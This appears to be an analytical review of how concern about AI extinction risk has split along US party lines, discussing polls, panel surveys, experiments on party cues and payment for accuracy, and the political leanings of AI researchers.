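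By April 2025, Democrats were slightly more worried than Republicans on a similar question. A poll by political scientists, reported in the Cobb County Courier, found that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed AI would threaten the future of humanity. Two months later, Pew found the parties equally worried, so the date when Democrats became the more worried party depends on the question and is uncertain by about a year.

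Opinions of AI companies have divided along the same lines. The Axios Harris Poll 100 is an annual rating of the reputations of America's most visible companies. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Republicans rated OpenAI 1 point higher than Democrats did in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The partisan gap also grew for Nvidia, Meta and X. The newspaper concluded that Democrats had almost no favourable view of AI companies, but this seems too strong, since 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year. (The figure for Republicans was 44%.)

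Anthropic was an exception, with a gap of only 1 point. Earlier in 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered federal agencies to stop using its products after the company refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Some Republicans may have rated Anthropic lower because of the order, which would explain why it lacked the Republican advantage that OpenAI had. But the poll first included Anthropic in 2026, so there is no earlier rating for comparison. These ratings are also a poor measure of perceived danger, since a person can admire a company and still think its products might kill everyone.

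### What party leaders did and when

If supporters took their views from party leaders, the leaders should have taken clear positions before the gap changed, but the dates only partly fit that sequence.

Joe Biden issued an executive order in October 2023 that included new safety standards for AI. After Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration favoured deregulation and competition with other countries, and it reversed some of the earlier federal oversight. But Republicans were divided. Their 2025 tax and spending bill originally included a 10-year moratorium on state laws regulating AI. The moratorium would have denied states that passed such laws access to $500 million of federal funding. Seventeen Republican governors opposed it, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. In December, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws.

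The difference between Trump and the left became much clearer in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the AI race, The Blaze reported. But Sanders also had an ally on the right in Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser. The two were the main speakers at a Washington forum where participants called for a much stronger response to AI, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Sanders said there that Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties, and he called Trump's ignorance of AI embarrassing.

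Most of the drop in Republicans' concern came before these events. In Pew's surveys, it fell from 59% to 55% while Biden was still president, and to 50% by June 2025, a few weeks before the Senate vote. It fell by only 1 more point in the following year, which included Trump's order against state laws. The arguments of September 2026 came after Pew's latest survey, which ended on 28 June, but they might have affected later polls, including those on the pace of AI development.

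The timing fits Democrats slightly better, because their concern rose by 5 points in the year that included the order, but it had also risen by 5 points the year before.

### What officials believed

A politician's public position may not match what she privately thinks is likely. Surveys of officials can help, but the best ones were done before AI became a prominent partisan issue.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of elected officials in counties, municipalities and townships, with 524 respondents in 2022 and 504 in 2023. In 2022, 37% expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be positive and 35% expected it to be negative. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, 22% expected a positive effect and 55% a negative one. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most risks and benefits. A negative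 effect can be far milder than a catastrophe, so these results are only indirect evidence of officials' views on extinction.

The officials disagreed more about regulation, but the gap halved from 32 points to 16 as support for government regulation of AI rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. Even if each survey had included only 150 Republicans, a 25-point rise would be more than twice the margin of error. Republican officials came to favour regulation while a Democrat was president, so their support did not simply depend on which party would be in charge of it.

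These opinions may not have been firm. Only 30% of the officials felt informed enough to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought it unlikely that they would have to make any in the next few years. Officials who know little about AI and don't expect to decide anything about it soon have little reason to work out a position, and might well adopt their party's later.

### How a new issue becomes partisan

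Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied state legislators in the same period. In December 2021 they emailed a survey to 7,355 legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states completed it, a response rate of about 2%. They also examined the debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad support for regulation in both parties, even for some kinds they had expected to be controversial.

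Selection effects may have exaggerated this agreement. Legislators who answer an email about AI are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues, and perhaps more willing to regulate it. The case studies covered only bills that became law, so they left out any that failed because the parties disagreed.

Jacobson and colleagues suggest four things that can turn a new issue into a partisan one. The first is how legislators define the problem. They may treat AI as something new, or as a cause of inequality, crime or another problem on which the parties already have positions. The second is the proposed remedy, since a ban offends many more people than a task force to study AI. The third is who asks for the law. Academics may seem credible to both parties, while civil rights groups or technology executives may alienate one. The fourth is the policy area to which the issue becomes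 attached, such as insurance, labour or criminal justice, each of which has its own interest groups and familiar arguments.

Advocates can exploit this last point, which the researchers call "subsystem shopping". They could present a bill limiting software that screens job applicants as a measure against racial discrimination, or as protection for employers against buying faulty products. The rules might be nearly the same, but the first version would be more likely to divide a legislature by party. Jacobson and colleagues conclude that agreement became harder as AI became tied to issues that already divided the parties, lobbying became better coordinated, and legislators moved from mild measures to stronger ones.

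Their theory is about legislation, but something similar may have happened to public opinion. Common Dreams cites an Associated Press poll in which about two-thirds of Democrats were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. Only about four in ten Republicans were as concerned. A Democrat who comes to dislike AI because of the water and electricity that data centres use might then give a gloomier answer when a pollster asks about extinction. This would be value contamination, because her estimate would have changed for a reason that has no bearing on whether AI will kill everyone. It could happen even if she didn't know what any politician thinks about extinction. But linking AI to an environmental issue doesn't always divide people. In the same poll, about 60% of voters supported limits on new data centres, whatever their party.

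### Testing four explanations

One strong piece of evidence supports the theory that people followed party cues. In Pew's surveys, opinion changed among liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans but not significantly among moderates. People with strong political views probably pay more attention to their leaders and have more reason to agree with them. However, most of the Republican change came before Trump's clearest actions on AI, and in September 2026 Republicans could hear opposite messages from Trump and Bannon. YouGov also found that conservatives were almost as worried about extinction in 2026 as in 2023. If Trump's supporters had taken their forecasts from him, they should have become less worried. Experiments that show a cue to randomly chosen people are a much better test of the theory.

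People may also have changed their estimates because they trusted one administration more than another. In May 2023, when Biden was president, 59% of Republicans were not confident in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, according to a Fox News poll cited by Gizmodo. In March 2025, with Trump in office, only 38% of Republicans distrusted the United States to regulate it, compared with 56% of Democrats, as Anderson and Bishop reported. The partisan gap in Pew's surveys shifted most, by 10 points, between August 2024 and June 2025, when the presidency changed hands.

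This could be a reasonable response to new facts. Suppose a Democrat uses the same three steps as Ruth and Tom did earlier. She puts the chance that institutions fail to correct a dangerous AI at 0.3 under Biden and 0.5 under Trump, and everything else stays the same:

Under Biden: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 6%

Under Trump: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10%

Her catastrophe estimate rises by two-thirds because of an honest judgement about the government, though party loyalty may have produced that judgement. By the same reasoning, a Republican who trusted Trump more than Biden should have lowered his estimate.

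Trust in the president can't be the whole explanation, though. The gap in Pew's surveys began to narrow before the presidency changed hands, and Democratic concern rose by another 5 points between two surveys both conducted under Trump. In YouGov's polls, conservatives' concern about extinction barely changed overall, although greater trust in the government should have reduced it. Perhaps some conservatives trusted the government more but also heard more alarming news, and the two effects cancelled out.

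A third possibility is that people changed their party but not their opinion of AI, which could produce Pew's totals. Suppose each party has 100 supporters, and 46 Democrats and 59 Republicans are mainly concerned about AI. If 10 of those concerned Republicans become Democrats, and 10 Democrats who are not mainly concerned become Republicans, the figures become 56 and 49 without anyone changing their mind about AI. Pew found these same percentages in 2026.

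But switching this widespread and selective is hard to believe. A tenth of each party would have had to leave for the other within three years, with only worried people going one way and only less worried people going the other. In YouGov's polls, the same kind of exchange would have had to replace 19 of every 100 liberals. Pew also found the change among liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans, who are the least likely to switch parties. Some moderate Democrats who were worried about AI may have begun to call themselves liberal, which would raise the figure for liberal Democrats without affecting the party's total. Changes of label could account for a few points, but probably not for most of the shift.

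News could have reached the groups differently in two ways. One group might have heard more about AI, and Democrats did report hearing more in the 2026 Annenberg survey, by 9 points. In YouGov's April 2023 follow-up, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used them. If hearing about AI made as large a difference as using it, the 9-point difference in exposure would create a partisan gap of about 2 points (0.09 × 26), far less than the 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives.

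The content of the news may matter more than the amount. Shaikh and Moran (2022), cited by Jacobson and colleagues, found that left-leaning outlets were more likely to emphasise the risks of facial recognition, while right-leaning outlets were more likely to promote its security benefits and warn about abuses by authoritarian governments abroad. If coverage of AI in general has diverged in this way, the views of people who believe what they read would drift apart even without party loyalty. This effect would be hard to distinguish from that of party cues, because much political news is about what party leaders think.

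### What re-interviewing the same people would add

Pollsters usually interview a different sample each time and compare the totals, which shows the net change in a group but not which individuals changed. Suppose that 42 out of 100 liberals were concerned in 2023 and 61 out of 100 in 2026. The polls would show the same result if 19 people became concerned and nobody stopped, if 35 became concerned and 16 stopped, or if nobody changed their mind but a fifth of the group left and were replaced by more worried people.

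A panel survey, which interviews the same people repeatedly, could separate changes in worry from changes in how people label their ideology. It could group people by the ideology they reported at the start, so later changes of label would not affect the comparison. If people who called themselves liberal in 2023 became more worried as a group, even though some had since dropped the label, changes of label could not explain the increase.

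Panels also remove the effect of traits that stay the same. A woman who was more worried in 2026 than in 2023 had the same sex and probably the same religion and temperament in both years, so those traits alone can't explain the change. They might still explain why she reacted to an event differently from other people.

To separate the remaining explanations, interviewers would need to ask people each time how likely they think a catastrophe is, how much they trust the government, what news about AI they have heard, and what they know about where the parties stand. If changing trust was responsible, estimates should have risen most among people whose trust fell, and their trust should have fallen first. If party cues were responsible, Democrats should have changed their estimates after learning where their party's leaders stood, and by much more than Democrats who never learned it. If alarming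 news was responsible, people who heard the same warnings and found the sources equally credible should have changed their estimates by similar amounts, whatever their party.

Some of the necessary data may already exist. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports that its respondents belong to a standing panel, and that 3,488 of the 4,069 members invited in June 2026 took part. Some of them may have answered the same question in earlier years. YouGov records the party its panel members named in the past and uses it for weighting. It could also use those records to compare people by the party they named before 2023, which would be an easy way to test whether people changing parties affected the gap.

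Even good panel data would leave some doubt about cause and effect. A person might lose trust in the president because he resists a slowdown that she already wants, in which case her fear of AI caused her distrust. Or a single event, such as a widely reported accident, could both lower her trust and raise her estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Interviews shortly before and after a major announcement would narrow the possibilities, since less else would have changed in between.

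Another problem is that people's answers vary randomly, as the Annenberg Public Policy Center's repeated interviews showed. Many people who appear to have changed their minds may only have given a slightly different answer to a question they had never thought much about. With three or more interviews, researchers could check whether a change lasted. People also drop out of panels, and if the most distrustful leave first, the country will look more trusting than it is.

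## Experiments on party cues, framing and incentives

Even a good panel survey can leave cause and effect unclear. Experiments avoid this problem for anything researchers can control. Researchers randomly choose who sees a politician's statement, a set of headlines or an offer of payment, so the people who see it are similar, on average, to those who don't in age, party, religion and trust. If the two groups' answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the statement, headlines or offer caused the difference.

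Because researchers can't assign people to a party, they can only vary something through which party might affect an answer, such as a leader's statement. An effect in an experiment doesn't prove that the same cause produced the gap between parties in polls. For example, a statement by Donald Trump might lower Republicans' catastrophe estimates by 5 points in an experiment but have no effect on national figures if few Republicans have heard it.

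Showing that a message affects Democrats and Republicans differently takes a much larger sample than showing that it has any effect. If each party makes up half the sample, the margin of error on the difference between the message's effects on the two parties is twice the margin on its overall effect. For a yes-or-no question with answers near 50%, getting the margin on the difference down to 5 points would take about 1,500 people in each of four groups (Democrats and Republicans, with and without the message), or 6,000 in all.

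### Attaching a party to AI

There appears to be no published experiment in which participants learned a party's position on AI extinction and then estimated the probability of extinction. The closest experiments link a party to AI in other ways and measure policy support or persuasion.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke told some Americans about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republican candidates, to test whether partisans would discount the information about their own party. They also asked whether the development, training and use of powerful AI systems should stop immediately. Of 1,477 people who rated Republicans far above Democrats (5.4 against 2.45 on a seven-point scale), 41% said yes.

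A change in that figure would be hard to interpret as a change in perceived danger. A Republican who reads that Democrats are using AI to deceive voters might support a ban to stop the Democrats, without changing her estimate of the chance of extinction. The information was also about what a party's candidates did with AI, whereas a party cue is usually about what they think of it.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) ran a preregistered experiment in which 2,144 Americans each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. Some first read a short message saying that ChatGPT was biased against their party. ChatGPT persuaded them 28% less than it persuaded people who had read a neutral message. In the transcripts, people who had read the warning argued back more and were less receptive, which may explain the difference.

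If a similar label weakened warnings about AI by the same proportion, it would change a catastrophe estimate noticeably but not hugely. In the earlier example, a researcher's warning moved Clara from 5% to 17%. If someone had first told her that the researcher was biased against her party, and the warning had then moved her 28% less, she would have ended up at about 14%.

The experiment can't show whether this would be party loyalty or good sense, because anyone should trust a source less after hearing that it is biased. Tappin and colleagues' objection to experiments with party endorsements applies here too. But the result supports the idea that differences in trust can divide people who hear the same argument.

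A direct test of party cues would be fairly easy to run, because Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon have both called for a stronger response to AI. Researchers could ask participants how well informed they think each man is about AI, then truthfully attribute that position to Sanders, Bannon or neither, and finally ask for the probability of a catastrophe. If Republicans followed Bannon even when they thought he knew nothing about AI, loyalty would explain this better than trust in his knowledge. Some participants should also receive factual information about the risk, since Tappin and McKay found that information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues.

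### A trial of economic and cultural identity

Researchers can also study group loyalty by reminding people of a group they belong to without telling them what its members think. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026), a trial registered in August, randomly assigns participants to reflect on their membership of an economic group or a cultural group, or to skip the exercise. Participants then divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different economic and social consequences of AI, and say how much they support policies on inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination.

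Participants report what they expect from AI before they reflect on any identity, so the trial will not show whether identity changes forecasts. It could show that people with the same expectations want different things done once they think of themselves as, for instance, workers or Christians, which would help explain why the parties often disagree more about AI policy than about AI risk. To test forecasts as well, half of the participants could state their expectations after the identity exercise.

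The trial is due to run until 1 November 2026 and has no results yet. With 600 participants, it should usually detect a difference of 0.28 standard deviations between any two of its three groups. The exercise's effects on two identity groups would have to differ by about 0.56 standard deviations to be detected as reliably, for the same reason that comparing effects by party takes a large sample. A few minutes of reflection rarely produces effects that large.

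### Headlines about extinction

The largest experiments on how people respond to warnings about extinction did not mention political parties. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered studies, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants from the online pool Prolific. All participants were in the United States except 1,500 British participants in the second study.

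Three groups each read five headlines with short introductory texts. One group read only about existential threats, another only about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and another only about benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style and political tone consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Average ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. An increase of 0.28 is what we would see if 28 people in every 100 moved up by one point and nobody else changed. On a ten-point scale in the third study, the rise was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses. (The researchers registered 69 across the three studies,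 and with that many tests some will appear to succeed by chance.)

These ratings differ slightly from catastrophe estimates because the question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Someone who had just learned that AI could kill everyone might give a higher rating without thinking that it will. Hoes and Gilardi recognised that the question might mix likelihood with impact, and in the later studies they also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years. In their article, they report how the extinction headlines affected answers to that question for immediate harms but not for existential ones. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a few headlines can change how dangerous AI seems, but weaker evidence that they change how likely people think a catastrophe is.

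In the first study, the extinction headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points. In the third study, the rise was 0.12 points and was not significant after correction. Perhaps frightening news makes people gloomier about AI in general. If reading about immediate harms also raises extinction ratings, environmental objections to AI could raise people's extinction estimates. Comparing the extinction ratings of people who read only about immediate harms with those of the control group would test this.

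Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, and found no consistent evidence that it does. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), accepts that this counts against a simple version of the distraction argument as applied to individuals, but points out that funding and regulators' attention could still shift.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that people are much more worried about present risks than about future catastrophes. A blog post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, objects that people only rated extinction as less likely, which doesn't mean they were less concerned about it. The objection seems right, because people rated the potential impact of existential and immediate risks about equally, and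 immediate harms such as bias are already happening.

Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples by ideology, but their article doesn't compare the effects on liberals and conservatives. Anyone could do so with the public data, but the comparison might not be very informative. The rise of 0.31 on the ten-point scale had a p-value of 0.04, which implies a margin of error of about 0.3. The margin for a difference in effect between two equally sized political groups would be about 0.6. Even if the headlines had raised liberals' ratings by 0.62 without affecting conservatives' ratings, the study would only just have detected the difference. Combining the five-point ratings from the first and third studies would help.

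The date also matters, because Republicans were still the more worried party in Pew's 2024 survey and liberal concern rose mostly afterwards. In 2026, Democrats might find the same headlines more believable than they would have in 2024, and Republicans might find them less believable.

### Which warnings people find persuasive

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared extinction with other themes that campaigners might use. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four of the messages at random and chose the ones most and least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition.

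Of the six themes, jobs and children did best, and existential risk had the lowest average score. According to the paper's summary, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues report only one clear political difference. The theme of weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which they attribute to a focus on security. They describe children's safety as a concern of both parties, and do not report that Trump and Harris voters reacted differently to messages about extinction.

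The result for weapons could affect how we interpret partisan gaps. Someone who expects terrorists to use AI to make a deadly virus expects an AI catastrophe, but she may not think of it when a pollster asks whether AI will destroy humanity. If Republicans are more likely to imagine AI as a weapon and Democrats to imagine it escaping control, a question that suggests only one of these could make the parties seem further apart than they are. An experiment could test this by randomly varying which kind of catastrophe the question describes.

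The message test can't show how much any theme changed people's views, because it had no control group and asked people to choose between messages. Someone who is certain that AI will kill everyone might still choose the message about jobs, because she thinks a petition could protect jobs but couldn't prevent extinction. The choices are also relative, so if Trump voters pick messages about weapons more often than Harris voters do, they must pick some other theme less often, even if both groups find that theme equally persuasive.

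A single message can also lower its theme's average score. One of the three mental health messages, about an AI therapist that left the speaker unsure what was real, scored very badly. Without it, the theme would have averaged about zero, meaning that people chose the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. Extinction also had only three messages, so some of that theme's weakness could come from the wording.

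Wording may matter for political reasons too. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* claims that the word "safety" has become toxic to the Trump administration because of its association with AI ethics, but that its officials will engage with extinction risk once someone explains it. This is one writer's impression of people in Washington. Pollsters could test whether it holds for Republican voters by describing the same danger as an "AI safety" problem to half of them and as a loss of control to the rest.

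### Paying people to be accurate

Incentive experiments pay participants for accurate answers, which gives them a reason to answer carefully without changing the information they receive. If a partisan gap shrinks when participants are paid, some of the original gap did not come from firm beliefs.

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tried this in two surveys of Americans while George W. Bush was president, with 618 respondents in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. They asked about facts such as unemployment, the federal debt and the price of petrol. They measured bias as how often partisans made errors that suited their own party, minus how often they made errors that didn't. For example, a Republican who underestimated unemployment made an error that suited her party, because Bush was a Republican.

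Without payment, 39.6% of answers were errors that favored the respondent's party and 28.1% were errors that didn't, a bias of 11.5 points. When respondents earned $1 or $2 for each correct answer, the figures were 34.8% and 28.7%, a bias of 6.1 points. Payment therefore reduced the bias by 5.4 points, or almost half, but the margin of error is about 5 points, so the true reduction could be tiny or nearly the whole bias.

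Bias also fell without payment. In 2008, some respondents instead read that the questions had right and wrong answers and that it was really important to answer accurately. Their bias was 3.4 points, compared with 3.8 among people who were paid and 9.9 among people who received neither the message nor payment.

Both incentives had about half as much effect when the questions mentioned President Bush, although that difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, a pollster who asks whether the Trump administration will prevent an AI disaster should expect more partisan answers than one who asks only about the disaster.

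Prior and colleagues also found that bias increased with political knowledge among people without an incentive, but not among people with one. This suggests an alternative to Kahan's identity-based explanation of why the most numerate partisans were the most polarised. Well-informed partisans may be better at recognising which answer helps their side, but stop giving it when asked to be accurate. Kahan's participants differed in numeracy rather than political knowledge, so the two patterns may have different causes.

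*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments in which small payments for correct answers and for "don't know" sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers.

Paying for "don't know" helps separate people who believe something from people who are guessing. Suppose a question has four options, and a correct answer earns $1 while "don't know" earns 40 cents. Someone with no idea would make 25 cents on average by guessing, so she does better to admit it. Someone who is 60% sure of an answer expects 60 cents from giving it. If only correct answers paid, the person with no idea might as well choose the answer her party would like. Bullock and colleagues concluded that Americans know little about politics but often recognise how little they know.

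### Paid forecasts of inflation

All of those questions were about the present or the past. Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, paid people for forecasts, which are closer to what AI polls ask for. They asked about 1,000 Americans in September 2024 and about 1,000 in March 2025, including roughly half of the first group, to predict inflation over the next year. Some participants were promised $4, to be paid a year later, while others could earn up to $10 depending on how close they came to the official figure.

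In the unpaid forecasts, Republicans' average was higher than Democrats' before the presidency changed hands and lower afterward. Democrats' average rose from 1.7% to 11.6%, while Republicans' fell from 6.0% to −2.1%. Paying people for accuracy reduced the gap between the parties by about 70%, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. The results are preliminary, but they show that a partisan gap in forecasts can reverse within months without most forecasters changing what they sincerely expect.

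| Questions | Incentive | Reduction in partisan gap or bias | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic facts, 2004 | $1 per correct answer | 37% | Prior and colleagues |
| Economic facts, 2008 | $2 per correct answer | 62% | Prior and colleagues |
| Economic facts, 2008 | Appeal for accuracy | about two-thirds | Prior and colleagues |
| Disputed facts, including climate change and gun sales | Payment for correct answers | about one-third | Peterson and Iyengar (2021), cited by Rholes and Wabitsch |
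| Inflation over the next year, 2024–2025 | Up to $10 for accuracy | about 70% | Rholes and Wabitsch |

Part of the reversal in AI polls could be expressive too. If 70% of the 9-point gap on extinction in the September 2026 Politico poll were expressive, less than 3 points would reflect real disagreement. But the expressive share is probably smaller for AI than for inflation, at least until voters see the danger as the president's responsibility. People routinely credit or blame him for inflation, but few are probably used to judging him by the chance of an AI catastrophe.

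### Whether payment reveals sincere beliefs

Payment in these experiments might change what people believe, although the simplest interpretation is that they knew the truth and hid it until they were paid to be honest. In Prior and colleagues' 2008 survey, people typically spent 9 seconds on a screen without an incentive and 30 seconds when they were paid. They may have spent some of the extra time working out an answer for the first time. *Partisan Bias in Surveys* notes that political scientists widely accept that people make up many survey answers on the spot, so there may be no earlier belief for payment to uncover.

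Prior and colleagues allow that a partisan answer may be either a lie or a lazy guess. A Democrat who didn't know the unemployment rate under Bush could guess that it was high because a Republican was in charge, and payment might make her look for a better answer. Similarly, someone who has never considered the probability of extinction from AI might start from whether she likes the people running the technology companies.

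Payment can also encourage a different kind of insincerity, in which people give the answer they expect the researchers to mark as correct, whether or not they believe it. A conservative who thinks academics exaggerate climate change could still give the academics' answer to earn a dollar. Payment would then make the parties' beliefs look more alike than they are.

The partisan gap that remains after payment is equally hard to interpret. In Peterson and Iyengar's experiment, two-thirds of the gap remained, perhaps because people sincerely disagreed about climate change and gun sales, or perhaps because a small payment didn't outweigh the discomfort of conceding a point to the other side.

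The economist Bryan Caplan raises a different objection in *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, a blog post about Bullock and his co-authors' experiments. He argues that elections are much more like the unpaid survey than the paid one, because nobody pays voters to be right and a single vote almost never decides the outcome. He is right that unpaid answers may be the better guide to how people vote, but they are a worse guide to what people would conclude about AI if they tried to get it right, which is what matters for judging whether politics has distorted their forecasts.

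### Why nobody can pay for extinction forecasts

Researchers can reward honest probabilities with a scoring rule, which pays people according to how close their stated probability was to what happened. Suppose a survey pays $10 multiplied by (1 − error²), where the error is the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Priya thinks there is a 20% chance of rain tomorrow. If she says 20%, she can expect

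$10 × [1 − (0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8²)] = $8.40.

If she says 0%, she can expect only $8.00. Under this rule, her true belief always earns the most on average.

A respondent who is paid for the accuracy of her extinction forecast can collect only if extinction doesn't happen. If she thinks the chance is 20% and says so, she gets $9.60 if she survives, but she would get $10 for saying 0%. Everyone therefore earns the most by saying 0%, whatever they believe, so the payment would make the parties appear to agree when they may not.

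Researchers could instead give respondents money now and ask them to repay it with interest if humanity survives. Respondents who expect to be dead by then should accept a high interest rate, but so should those who are short of cash or don't intend to repay. Long delays weaken any payment as an incentive, since few people would think harder today for $10 in 50 years.

A pollster could add an appeal for accuracy to a question about extinction, because the appeal doesn't require knowing the outcome. If the partisan gap shrank, some of it was probably expressive. But the appeal that worked in 2008 came with a promise to show people how many answers they had got right, which a pollster can't offer for a question about extinction.

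Payment would work for shorter-term questions about the steps that could lead to a catastrophe. In the example of Ruth and Tom, the steps were whether someone builds AI able to take over, whether its goals conflict with ours, and whether institutions fail to correct the problem. A survey in late 2026 could ask for separate probabilities that, by the end of 2027, an AI system will pass a named test, a developer will report one of its systems acting outside its control, and a federal agency will block the release of a model. Each question would have an answer within about 15 months.

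Researchers could pay a random half of the sample for accuracy on questions about government action and ask everyone for an unpaid extinction estimate. Suppose that, without payment, Democrats put the chance of an agency blocking a model at 10% and Republicans at 30%, and that payment narrows the figures to 18% and 22%. Most of the apparent disagreement would then be expressive, or would disappear with a little thought, so it couldn't easily justify different extinction estimates. If the figures stayed at 10% and 30% with payment, and people who expected regulators to act also gave lower extinction estimates, a real difference in factual beliefs would be a much better explanation for the partisan gap in those estimates.

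The questions would have to cover timelines and danger separately. They would also be least informative about whether an advanced AI's goals would conflict with ours. A reported accident with today's systems is some evidence about that, but people might disagree about how to interpret it, as they did in Plous's study of nuclear power.

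## What is known about experts and AI safety researchers

Experts know much more about AI than the public does, so if left-wing and right-wing experts gave different catastrophe estimates, ignorance would be a poor explanation. Experts also disagree enough that politics could explain some of the variation. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who puts it below 1%. Field also cites an AI Impacts survey of conference authors, in which about 40% of respondents gave catastrophic outcomes a chance of more than 10%.

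Five surveys of specialists since 2019 each provide some of the relevant data, but none reports catastrophe estimates by party or ideology. To find out whether politics explains any of the differences in experts' estimates, researchers would have to ask the same experts about their politics and their estimates, then publish the two together.

### Where AI researchers stand politically

The most detailed figures on researchers' politics come from a survey about whether AI systems could have feelings or experiences of their own. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 people who had published in leading AI venues and 825 American adults in May 2024. Both groups placed themselves on a left-right scale from 0 to 10.

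Of the 459 researchers who gave a position, 70% were left of the midpoint and 16% were right of it. Among the public, the figures were 44% and 37%. The researchers' answers also varied less, with a standard deviation of about 2 points compared with 3 for the public.

That narrower spread would weaken any correlation between politics and forecasts. Among the public, a 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17. If each step to the right changed researchers' estimates by the same amount as the public's, and their estimates varied just as much for other reasons, the correlation among researchers would be about 0.11. Politics would then explain about 1% of the variance in their estimates, compared with 3% among the public. A smaller correlation among researchers therefore wouldn't be enough to show that expertise makes people less partisan.

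The scale may also mean different things to different researchers. About half came originally from Asia, a third from Europe, and only 15% from North America. A researcher who grew up in China and one who grew up in Texas could both choose 4 and have very different views of the state. Many of those from outside North America have no loyalty to an American party, so the partisan gap in American polls can't simply be applied to them.

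Researchers and the public gave similar forecasts despite their different politics. The median researcher saw a 25% chance that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and a 70% chance by 2100. The public's medians were 30% and 60%. These forecasts are timelines of a sort, but a system could have subjective experience without being especially capable or dangerous. The two groups also differ in age, sex, nationality and knowledge of AI, and any of these differences could have cancelled out an effect of politics. Dreksler and colleagues ran exploratory regressions that included political views, but don't discuss them in the main article.

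American Democrats are more likely than Republicans to want AI regulated, yet only 41% of these mostly left-leaning researchers wanted governments to pass regulation now on AI with subjective experience, compared with 66% of the public. Something else outweighed any general preference for regulation on the left. The researchers may have thought such systems less urgent, or may have disliked rules that would apply to their own work.

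### Experts compared with voters

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 120 researchers who had written machine learning papers and 400 registered American voters. Participants estimated the probability, from 0% to 100%, of 18 risks from advanced AI over the next decade or two, including economic disruption, terrorist weapons, rule by an AI and human extinction. They rated the impact of each risk separately. Questions about concern are hard to interpret because their answers mix probability and impact.

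Voters thought the risks more likely and more damaging than experts did. The difference in perceived likelihood was particularly clear for the three existential risks. But the two groups ranked the risks similarly, and both thought existential risks were less likely and more damaging than economic or ethical ones.

Politics does little to explain why experts are less worried than voters. Suppose these experts leaned left as much as those in the 2024 survey, so that the share on the left was about 25 points higher than among voters. If liberals were 17 points more likely than conservatives to be worried, as YouGov found in September 2026, politics would make experts about 4 points more likely than voters to be worried (0.25 × 17). If conservatives were 3 points more likely to be worried, as YouGov found in 2023, politics would lower the share of worried experts by less than 1 point. The first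 effect is in the wrong direction, and the second is negligible.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that experts may play down risks that their own work could cause, or that voters may overreact to frightening subjects such as terrorism, but they couldn't tell which. If experts play down the risks, professional interest distorts their estimates, and asking about their party wouldn't reveal it.

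The researchers asked voters about their party and their approval of Joe Biden, and used party to weight the voters, but they don't compare Democrats' estimates with Republicans' in their article. Anyone could try this with the public data, but the design effect was 2.8, so the 396 voters in the final sample provide about as much information as 141 people chosen at random. If two-fifths of those 141 belonged to each party and individual estimates had a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on the difference between the parties' averages would be about 9 points.

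### Whom researchers trust

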